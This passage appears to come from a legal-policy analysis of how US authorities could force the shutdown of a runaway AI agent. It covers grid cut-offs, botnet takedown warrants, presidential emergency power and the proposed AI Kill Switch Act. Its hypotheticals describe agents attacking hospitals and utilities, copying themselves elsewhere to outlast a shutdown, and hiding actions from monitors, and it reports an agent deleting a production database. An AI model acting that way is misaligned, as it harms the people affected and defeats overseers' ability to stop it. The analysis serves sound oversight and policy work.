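The Loudoun fire is the best guide to what a deliberate cut would achieve, because the computers kept running for days without a grid connection. In the 2024 and 2026 events, the data centers' own protective equipment switched them off grid power without any instruction from a utility. That behavior worries grid engineers, who have to balance supply and demand from second to second. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) predicts mandatory rules that would make data centers stay connected through brief disturbances. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that North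 America's grid reliability body fears cascading outages if nobody regulates the largest sites. Cutting off one building should be manageable, but cutting off a whole district at once to catch one agent could endanger the wider grid.

Some new sites barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would rely mainly on their own power plants. These plants can be unreliable. In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours, but its diesel generators kept it running.

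### A timeline for Variant B

Suppose the agent runs at a third-party host in Northern Virginia and has reached the control systems of several utilities, so that section 215A applies. Apart from the 15-day limit, the times below are guesses, and fairly optimistic ones:

1. Hour 0: After days of tracing, officials have the address of the building.
2. Hour 3: The President signs a determination that a grid security emergency exists, sends it to the Energy Secretary and notifies Congress.
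3. Hour 6: The Secretary consults the grid operators and other agencies as far as time allows, then signs an order to the local utility. PJM receives a copy so that it can prepare for the lost demand.
4. Hour 8: The utility's staff check which lines serve the building and who else depends on them, then disconnect it. The batteries take over, the generators start, and the agent goes on working.
5. Day 2 or 3: The fuel runs out, unless a supplier refills the tanks.
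6. Day 15: The order expires unless the President and the Secretary renew it.

The government could shorten the fifth step by stopping fuel deliveries, perhaps with an allocation order under the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court let officials use that act's wartime predecessor against a fuel oil dealer. The government could also order the host to keep its generators off. But a host that would obey that order would presumably also turn off the AI's servers if ordered to, which is quicker and doesn't cut off the other tenants.

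Cutting grid power is unnecessary if the host is cooperative, because its own electricians can open the main breaker and disable the generators, even if the agent has taken over the software that manages the building. The electricians need a telephone call and perhaps some legal protection. If the host is hostile, the utility can cut the power without its consent, but the host can start its generators and order more diesel.

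The timeline is much worse if the agent can use a second site. The first building's network connection would probably still work after the utility cut the power, and the agent could spend those two days copying itself elsewhere. If officials already knew of a second building, the Secretary could cover both in one order, but two utilities, possibly in different states, would have to act at the same time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems already run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Cutting the first building's network lines along with its power would help a good deal, if the government had the authority.

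In Variant A, the developer's own campus would be easier to find, but a developer that refuses to stop would probably use every generator it has. In Variant C, an order can cut power to a foreign customer's machines in Virginia, along with everyone else's in the building, but it cannot cut power to a data center abroad because American utilities do not serve it.

### What a slow cut is still good for

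Cutting the power can help even if backup generators keep the data center running for three days, provided the agent is still there when the fuel runs out. The test case unfolds over weeks, and an attack that would otherwise continue for another month does much less damage if it ends after three days. A host that has been ignoring officials may also start cooperating once it has to pay for tankers of diesel and answer questions from its other customers.

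A partial power cut can also help. If the generators can support only part of the building, the host has to choose which servers to keep on, and it would find it hard to justify turning off a hospital's patient records while leaving the agent running.

Cutting power from the grid is also useful because its weaknesses differ from those of the other responses. An agent that has stolen every password in the data center and corrupted the monitoring software may still be unable to stop a utility worker from opening a switch by hand. This advantage is smaller if the agent has also broken into the utility, as it has in the test case.

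All of this depends on knowing in advance which lines feed the building, how much fuel is in the tanks, who delivers more, and which neighbors would lose power along with the agent. If officials start finding this out only after the President has signed, they could easily use up most of the 15 days.

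## Acting without an emergency statute: court orders and inherent presidential power

For more than a decade, federal prosecutors have stopped harmful software without an emergency declaration by asking a judge for an injunction or a warrant. In at least two large cases, the judge granted an injunction within a day. Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route when companies refuse to act, but warn that a court order would take time. The main difficulty may instead be that the usual court orders assume somebody is committing a crime, and with a runaway AI agent there may be no such person. Without a court order or a statute, the President would have only his own constitutional power, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in 1952.

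### Injunctions and warrants

Most of the experience comes from botnets. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes the legal tools prosecutors use against them, chiefly these:

- Civil injunctions under 18 U.S.C. 1345. Prosecutors sue a person who is committing certain kinds of fraud, or is about to, and the court can take whatever action is warranted to prevent "continuing and substantial injury". A companion statute, section 2521, covers illegal interception of communications.
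- Seizure warrants. A judge must issue one if investigators show under oath that there is probable cause to believe that property is evidence of a crime, or that somebody used it to commit one.
- Remote-access warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016, a single magistrate judge has been able to let investigators search computers over the network, and seize or copy the data on them, when hackers have damaged machines in five or more federal court districts. Before that, the Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require simultaneous warrants in all 94 districts.

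Probable cause is a fairly low standard. Investigators need a fair probability, which can be less than an even chance, so they can apply for a warrant while much is still unknown. They normally have 14 days to carry it out, and a judge can let them do so at night.

An injunction can also bind companies that have done nothing wrong. In 2014, when the government acted against the Gameover Zeus botnet, a court ordered several internet domain registries to block the addresses the botnet's controllers used.

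### Two takedowns

Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords, had infected some 378,000 computers by 2008, including machines at hospitals and government agencies, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* puts its lifetime total at more than two million computers worldwide.

On April 11, 2011, prosecutors in Connecticut sued 13 unidentified "John Does" for fraud and illegal interception. On April 12, the court issued a temporary restraining order, and the government seized the Coreflood botnet's domain names and the five servers that controlled it, replacing the servers with its own. Infected computers regularly contacted the control servers for instructions. When one in the United States did so, the government's server sent the malware a command to stop running.

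The first stop commands went out about a day after the complaint. By April 22, the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 percent in the United States, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The government did not know how many machines were infected, so it measured the decline by the number of signals they sent each day. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program was no longer running, the staff could concentrate on repairs instead of trying to stop the loss of data.

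The command did not remove Coreflood, which tried to start again whenever the computer restarted. The government therefore asked for more time, and the court issued a preliminary injunction on April 25. The FBI planned to delete the program only from the machines of identifiable victims who consented in writing.

The second example, Cyclops Blink, was a botnet of thousands of network devices that prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence. A federal court in Pennsylvania first authorized the operation against it on March 18, 2022, and the Justice Department announced its success 19 days later, on April 6. Using a remote-access warrant, investigators removed the malicious software from the small number of devices that controlled the others and blocked the Russians' access to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that this cut off control of the whole network without anyone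 accessing the thousands of devices being controlled.

These times leave out the preparation. Coreflood had been operating for nearly a decade, and the FBI had investigated it before anyone went to court. In both cases, investigators also knew where to find the control servers that the infected machines depended on. A runaway agent may not take instructions from anyone, in which case the government could not stop it by replacing a control server and sending a stop command.

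But an agent that needs a large model depends on the machines where the model runs. In Variant B, the agent runs on servers rented from an American host. Investigators could ask a local judge for an ordinary warrant to seize those servers, then switch them off, which would stop the agent there just as a stop order would. The remote-access warrant would be more useful for copies on hijacked computers across the country. Rule 41 mentions searching, seizing and copying, not deleting, but the Pennsylvania court authorized the removal of malicious software in the Cyclops Blink case.

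Prosecutors would need help from other governments with machines abroad, as in Variant C. In the Coreflood case, Estonia seized several servers at the United States' request, but the restraining order allowed stop commands only to computers in the United States.

### When nobody intends the harm

The US Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1345 Injunctions Against Fraud* (2023) applies "if a person is" violating or about to violate one of the laws it lists. An AI agent is not a person in law, and fraud requires intent to defraud. In the Coreflood case, the government alleged that the defendants were using the software to commit wire fraud and bank fraud, according to the US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The consulting fees in the test case look like fraud or extortion, but the firm that built the agent may know nothing about them.

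The list of offenses is also short, covering frauds, banking violations and health care offenses but not hacking as such. The US Department of Justice warned that courts might lack authority to issue an injunction against a botnet that attacked websites or stole corporate data, and proposed adding hacking that affects at least 100 computers. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022) contains draft language for a similar change, which does not appear in the 2023 edition of the Code. The draft would expand the list of offenses but still require a person who was breaking the law, so it would not help if there were no such person.

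Warrants are more flexible because the owner of the property does not have to be a suspect. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's offices for photographs of a crime that nobody at the paper had committed. An innocent host could be searched on the same basis. But a warrant probably still requires that somebody committed a crime, and the federal hacking offenses that Rule 41 refers to require a person who knowingly sends harmful code or intentionally breaks into a computer.

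The government would be in its strongest position at the start, when nobody knows what is behind the attack. When Hugging Face reported its intrusion in July 2026, an investigator could have truthfully sworn that a criminal hacker was probably responsible. Once OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, that would have been much harder to swear, and prosecutors would have had to tell the judge what OpenAI had found. The government could then have more power over the agent before it understood the incident than afterward, which would be an awkward result.

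Prosecutors might also find an offender later. If the FBI tells the operator what its agent is doing, and the operator leaves it running and keeps the fees, a judge could infer that the operator had joined the fraud. The argument is weaker in Variant A if the developer sincerely thinks the government is wrong, because refusing to act is different from intending to defraud or break in, and good faith is a defense to fraud.

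Ordinary civil law may offer a better solution, because a plaintiff can win a negligence or nuisance case without proving criminal intent. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York granted Google an injunction against BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. Microsoft alleged several civil wrongs in its 2020 complaint against another botnet. A hospital attacked by an AI agent could sue the agent's operator for negligence and ask the judge to order the agent shut down until the trial.

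The federal government might bring such a suit itself. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railroad strike. It reasoned, without relying on a particular statute, that the government could ask its own courts to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. An agent disabling hospitals and utilities in several states seems at least as obstructive as a strike. But *Debs* is old and unpopular with supporters of organized labor, and modern courts are reluctant to develop federal nuisance law on subjects that Congress regulates. A state attorney general suing under state law might have an easier time.

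### The All Writs Act and Apple's locked phones

If a judge ordered the agent stopped and only the developer knew how to do it, prosecutors would turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The government called it "a residual source of authority" in a filing that appears in HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*. A judge can use the Act only to assist an existing case or warrant.

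In 1977 the Supreme Court used the All Writs Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspected gamblers were dialing. Almost forty years later, the government tried to apply that decision to Apple in two cases that people often confuse.

The better-known case followed the December 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, in which two attackers killed 14 people. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone used by one of them, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors asked for an order requiring Apple to help, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted it the same day, without first hearing from the company. She told Apple to disable the erasing function and the limit on guesses, and indicated that this might require custom software, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an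 Apple iPhone*.

Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every iPhone and raising First Amendment objections. In another filing, quoted by MacRumors (2016), it accused the government of treating the Act as an "all-powerful magic wand". On March 28 the government reported that it had got into the phone without Apple's help, and Pym withdrew her order the next day. No court decided, after hearing both sides, whether she had the authority to issue it.

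The second case concerned a drug dealer's phone in New York, which Apple could unlock without writing new software. The company had helped in at least 70 earlier cases. This time the magistrate judge asked Apple for its views before ruling, and on February 29, 2016, he refused the order. Orenstein (2016) gave two main reasons in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. First, Congress had considered legislation to the same effect and had not adopted it, so a court should not use the All Writs Act to supply the power. Second, even if the Act applied, three factors counted against the government: Apple's distance from the crime, the burden on the company, and the lack of any real need for its help. The government appealed, but then somebody provided the passcode.

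The three factors would favor the government much more in an AI emergency than they did in the Apple case, where the company had only sold a phone. In Variant A, the developer is running the agent on its own servers, so it is directly connected to the harm. Switching off the servers is also a small burden, because the developer doesn't have to create anything new. In Variant B, the host resembles the telephone company of 1977, since the agent is using its facilities. The original developer in Variant B is further removed, and an order to write software to find copies of the agent would raise the question that Pym's order left open. The developer might be the only company that could write it, which would at least help prove necessity.

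Orenstein's first reason is more troubling for the government. Congress has considered letting courts issue injunctions against hacking but has not done so. A company could argue that judges should not use the All Writs Act to claim a power that Congress considered giving them but did not. It could make the same argument if Congress considered a shutdown bill and failed to pass it. But a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and a bill can fail for many reasons unrelated to its merits.

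Judge Pym ruled in less than a day because she heard only the government's side. Judge Orenstein took almost five months, partly because the dealer pleaded guilty and the matter stopped being urgent. If the government told a judge that hospitals were losing their records, the judge would probably act on its word at first and hear the company within days.

### Truman and the steel mills

If the government cannot get a court order, or the President does not want to wait for one, he might order the data center closed and cite his powers as chief executive and commander in chief. President Truman relied on those powers in 1952, during the Korean War.

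The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger troops who needed steel for weapons. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to manage the mills for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

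The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and decided it on June 2, by six votes to three. Justice Black's majority opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. In 1947, Congress had even rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor disputes. Black added that a commander in chief cannot take private property just to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

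Justice Jackson agreed with the result, but his separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In this "zone of twilight", the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
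3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had not used them.

An order closing a data center would belong in the first category only if an emergency statute supported it. The government would argue for the second, since Congress has never voted on whether a President may shut down a runaway AI system and its silence is not a refusal. The company would argue for the third, pointing to the conditions in existing statutes, such as IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest and section 706's requirement of a threat of war, and to the requisition power that Congress let expire. A President who ignored all these limits would be acting similarly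 to Truman.

The company's argument is good but not conclusive. Congress considered and rejected a proposal to authorize seizures in 1947, but the drafters of IEEPA had no reason to think about runaway software in 1977. Most judges would probably place the order between the second and third categories. If Congress formally voted down a shutdown power, the order would move much closer to the third.

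### Repelling a sudden attack

The President's strongest argument is that he can defend the country against a sudden attack before Congress has time to act. The framers gave Congress the power to declare war but meant to leave the President free to repel sudden attacks. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld the blockade of Southern ports that President Lincoln had ordered before Congress met. The Court reasoned that a President must resist force without waiting for special legislation.

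*Youngstown* leaves some room for inherent presidential power in an emergency. Justices Burton and Clark both voted against Truman, but Burton wrote that the strike was not comparable to an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and left open what the President could do about one. Clark thought the Constitution gives the President extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress has not laid down a procedure. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. So at least four of the nine justices accepted that the President has some emergency power of his own.

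An order to close a data center is also easier to justify as self-defense than the steel seizure was. Truman wanted to run an industry, possibly for months. A President who closes a data center to stop an AI agent from breaking into power plants is trying to end the harm at its source, and might need only a few days.

Jackson would have been hard to persuade that the President has inherent power to act against a runaway AI agent. He would have given the commander in chief the widest latitude to use force "against the outside world", but not in a lawful economic dispute at home. A runaway agent in Texas falls between these two cases. It is doing real damage, but it belongs to an American company, and nobody has declared or intended hostilities. Jackson also observed that the framers knew about emergencies and, apart from allowing the suspension of habeas corpus during rebellion or invasion,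 gave the President no special powers to deal with them.

Timing further weakens the argument, because the agent in the test case operates for weeks, and a President who has known about it for ten days cannot easily claim that he had no time to consult anyone. If a judge could issue a warrant within hours, the President would have to explain why he did not ask for one. In 1952 the government said that the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act was too cumbersome for the crisis, but the Supreme Court still ruled against Truman's order.

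The President would also do better to send the FBI than the army, because Congress has long forbidden using the army to enforce ordinary laws unless the Constitution or a statute expressly authorizes it. The military has more freedom to act against the machines in Variant C that are abroad. Congress has recognized by statute that the military may conduct cyber operations, including secret ones, to defend the country. The statute mainly concerns attacks by foreign powers, but a President would have far more legal support for ordering the military to disable a foreign server than for closing a data center in Texas.

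### Compensation and due process

The owner of a closed data center would probably want money as well as an injunction. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay a coal company for losses during a wartime seizure of its mine. Justice Douglas relied on that case in *Youngstown* to argue that only Congress can authorize the seizure of a plant, because the government must pay for the plant and only Congress can raise the money.

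Douglas's reasoning applies more clearly to a President who takes over the servers than to one who orders their owner to turn them off. The government owed no compensation to the owners of gold mines it closed during the Second World War, because it had not taken possession of the mines. In 1952 the Court also denied compensation to oil companies whose storage facilities in Manila the army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A developer whose own AI agent was attacking hospitals would have a particularly weak claim to compensation, because property rights do not normally include a right to maintain a nuisance. An innocent tenant who lost service when the government closed the entire building would deserve more sympathy, but might have only a contract claim against the host.

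Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation when officials took their property unlawfully. This was one reason the Court ruled on the injunction instead of telling the steel companies to sue for compensation later. An AI company could make the same argument for an immediate hearing.

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down dangerous surface mines immediately, with a prompt hearing afterward. A stop order for an AI system could work similarly.

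But in the mining case, Congress had defined the danger and provided for the hearing. A President acting alone would have to invent both the standard and the procedure, and could change them the next day. Jackson treated due process as a limit on the President's duty to execute the laws, and thought this duty extended only as far as there was law to execute. A prompt hearing would make the order fairer to the company, but would not give the President authority to issue it.

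### Complying first and suing later

The legal question may matter little in practice, because companies might obey the President and argue about it afterward. The steel companies did that, and the government held their mills for almost eight weeks. If an AI company obeyed for only two days, engineers might have enough time to remove the agent.

Companies do not always obey the government. Apple resisted an order from a federal judge, and six weeks later the judge withdrew it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in 2026 despite the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. A developer could well refuse too if it thought that its model was safe and that shutting it down would ruin the business. Small hosts would be more likely to comply, especially if they had no loyalty to the customer.

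Compliance also reveals little about whether an order is legal. In *Youngstown*, the government cited President Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a California aircraft plant as precedent. Jackson replied that the owners had all but consented and that the seizure had been consistent with congressional policy. A long, open practice that Congress knew about and never challenged could be evidence of presidential power, but one frightened company obeying one order would not establish such a practice. If the emergency ended before a court ruled, the courts might never decide whether the order had been lawful.

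A company that obeyed an unauthorized presidential order could be liable for damages. Justice Clark cited *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a naval officer who had captured a ship on the President's instructions. Congress had authorized the capture of ships sailing to French ports, but this one was coming from a French port. The Supreme Court held that the instructions could not make the capture legal, and the officer had to pay damages. Officials today have more protection from such lawsuits, but a private host that disconnected a paying customer because of an unauthorized order might have no clear defense to a breach of contract claim, so its lawyers would probably ask the government to get a warrant first.

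## The AI Kill Switch Act: a proposed power to order a shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the federal government order an AI company to shut down its own system, which would settle most of the arguments about whether old statutes contain such a power. It would work well against a leading developer that refuses to act, but it probably doesn't cover the mid-sized firm or the rented servers in the test case.

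### What the Secretary could order

The bill would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the federal civilian cyber defense agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order. The bill requires no emergency declaration, governor's request or prior hearing, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order within hours.

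The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
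- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could tell the company to suspend one account, cut off all users, stop the model from processing requests, or shut it down. Milder steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one capability, also seem possible, since the bill's list is not exhaustive. Rules due 90 days after the bill became law would require companies to keep their systems capable of such measures.

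The company would carry out the order itself. The bill gives officials no direct access to a developer's servers, as the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency noted when Lieu and Moran introduced it. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

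A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issuance. The bill doesn't stop that court from suspending an order, but persuading it to do so would be harder than under the older statutes, because Congress would have given the clear authorization that the major questions doctrine requires.

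A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million. For a company that only just met the bill's revenue test, fines for 25 days of defiance could equal a year's revenue from the product. The bill contains no criminal penalty, and the Secretary could impose a fine only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing. If the company still refused to comply, the Attorney General could ask a judge for an injunction.

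The bill would not treat a failure to comply as a violation if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Congress presumably wants to spare companies that make honest mistakes, but a developer whose off switch failed during an attack could claim the same 30 days.

### A trigger both broad and late

Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires a minimum amount of harm. *AI is already too powerful*, an August op-ed by Lieu (2026), describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. Nobody intended the deletion, so the Secretary could arguably call it a loss-of-control scenario if the model behind the agent was large enough. A judge would probably find it disproportionate to shut down the whole model over one database, but the Secretary would have a basis for some kind of order.

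The bill also lets the government order a shutdown only after a covered incident has "occurred", however dangerous the model is. Lieu's op-ed describes a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, which suggests that the government could act on a warning sign. Under the bill's text, it could do so only if the warning sign were itself a covered incident, such as a model hiding its activity from a monitor.

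It is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to the July incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during a test using an unreleased OpenAI model, and the bill excludes red-teaming, or adversarial testing. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and a model the company offers to nobody would still fall outside the coverage rules.

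### The companies it covers

The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must operate it, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

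Read literally, the revenue test could exclude a leading company's newest model, because that model would have earned nothing the year before. CISA could solve this by treating a company's successive models as one technology. The bill requires CISA to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and judges would probably allow it some leeway in doing so. Although the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes, it accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term.

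In Variant A, a developer refuses to turn off an agent on its own servers. The bill fits this case well if the company sells access to the model. The agent has attacked hospitals and utilities without anyone intending it, which satisfies the trigger. The developer could hardly avoid the trigger by claiming that it intended the attacks, because it would be confessing to a crime.

The shutdown power is much less likely to work in Variant B. The agent may count as a covered system, because the frontier model inside it cost enough to train. But a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from it, so the Secretary probably could not send the firm an order. The host rents out machines, and its rent would be hard to count as revenue from the AI system. A cloud company that sells access to the same model through its own service might be covered for that service, but that coverage would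 not obviously extend to a customer's private copy on leased servers.

The original developer may well be a covered company, but it has no way to switch off the operator's agent, even if ordered to. CISA might prevent this problem by requiring developers to keep a remote switch in every copy they license. But the bill requires a switch for a covered technology "of such covered entity", and a developer could argue that a customer's modified copy is no longer its own. If CISA won that argument, the rule would change the licensing business considerably.

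The same difficulty is worse with models that anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the files, and a download may not count as a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Under the bill, CISA would consider how developers make their weights available, but that doesn't give the government anyone to send an order to once thousands of people have copies. The bill suits the "advanced closed-weight models" that Lieu referred to in August when he argued for passing it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

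In Variant C, location would matter less than control. An American developer that rents machines in Ireland could still have to turn off a model there, because the order is addressed to the company. The definition of a covered company does not mention nationality, so a large foreign developer might qualify, though it would be hard to collect a fine from one with no American assets. A small foreign operator renting servers in Virginia would escape the order for the same reason as the American firm in Variant B, and the government would do better to use IEEPA.

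The bill also sets no end date for an order. This avoids the risk that an agent starts running again when the order expires, but a company may have to persuade the Secretary or a court before it can restart its model.

### The sponsors' case

When Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the bill, he said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). His best evidence is the export-control directive that the Commerce Department issued to Anthropic on June 12, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The department had concluded that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and both models went offline after the directive.

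Lieu anticipated the objection that this proves the government already has the power it needs. He argued that officials had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument" that had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He seems right about the law. Export controls govern what foreigners may receive, so they can disrupt a product with customers all over the world. They are much less useful against an agent that an American developer runs for itself on servers in Texas, because there may be no export to forbid.

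But Lieu's office went too far in saying that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June and July episodes. By Lieu's own account, the government acted in June because it thought the models' safeguards were inadequate. That was a concern about what the models might do, but the bill requires an incident that has already happened. The bill would have given officials clearer procedures in June only if they had also found an incident, such as a model concealing something.

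The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. As the sponsors describe it, the poll concerned companies' ability to shut systems down, so it is weaker evidence of support for letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

### Would it work in time?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the main objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion, and more likely that officials would misuse it or create unexpected problems.

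He has a point about speed. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the agents at Hugging Face did their damage in three days, so officials may not learn of a similar attack in time to order a shutdown. The objection is weaker for an attack that lasts weeks, as in the test case, or when the victims report it themselves. A shorter reporting deadline would also be easy to write into the bill.

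Thierer also worries about a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. The engineering rules may have this effect, but the concern has little to do with the power to order a shutdown, which matters only once a company's own precautions have failed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answered broader concerns about innovation by comparing kill switches to brakes, which let people drive fast. He expects developers that can stop their agents to win customers from those that can't. If he is right, many developers would presumably build the switch without a law.

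Thierer observes that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. Supporters answer that the bill doesn't limit what anyone may build. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, opposes a pause in AI development because he fears Chinese competition, but he wants developers to have a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

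The risk of abuse is a more serious objection. Thierer considers a government kill switch over any information technology extraordinarily dangerous, and he raises First Amendment concerns. The bill's safeguards are a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and judicial review. But a member of the President's cabinet makes the finding, and some of the triggers are so broad that officials could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer if they looked hard enough. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February makes it plausible that an administration would look harder at a company it dislikes.

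### Governors and the Cato proposals

In an October 2026 commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that fear of AI could get officials into the habit of invoking emergency powers before there is an emergency. The commentary was mostly about governors. Many state disaster laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once governors declare a disaster, these laws often let them suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

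The commentary draws on COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Those limits came only after governors had used the powers, when opinions had already divided along party lines. Cato wants legislatures to set the rules for AI beforehand:

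- A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or an AI company's internal warning would not be enough.
- A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each declaration would have a fixed length, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
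- The law would list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

Cato answers the objection about speed by arguing that a governor could still act in the first hours, because these limits mainly stop a temporary emergency from becoming permanent. This is convincing for the limits on duration and the requirement of legislative approval, but less so for the requirement of findings, if a governor must wait for an independent body to finish its work before declaring an emergency. A law could let the governor act on preliminary evidence and require the independent finding within a few days.

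In Texas, the proposal to rule out commandeering would remove the governor's power to take over servers. That power is probably the closest thing the governor has to a stop order, and it could be used against a host that no federal bill covers. A legislature that removed it would need to replace it with a narrower one, such as authority to suspend a named system at a named site.

Lieu's bill would fail most of Cato's tests. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is an objective threshold, but an unintended goal is not, and the Secretary could act without an independent finding. Congress would receive a report but would not vote on the order, which could last indefinitely. Limiting orders to 30 days and requiring new evidence for each renewal would address much of the criticism without delaying the first order.

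### The proposals of November 2026

On November 18, California released a plan for a shutdown power of its own. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that companies develop independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in a September order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

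California could act when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. This trigger is better than the federal bill's in one respect, because officials would not have to wait for an incident. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the plan would also cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, with a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, reports that an order would remain in force while courts considered a challenge, and that companies would have to plan their shutdowns with their cloud providers.

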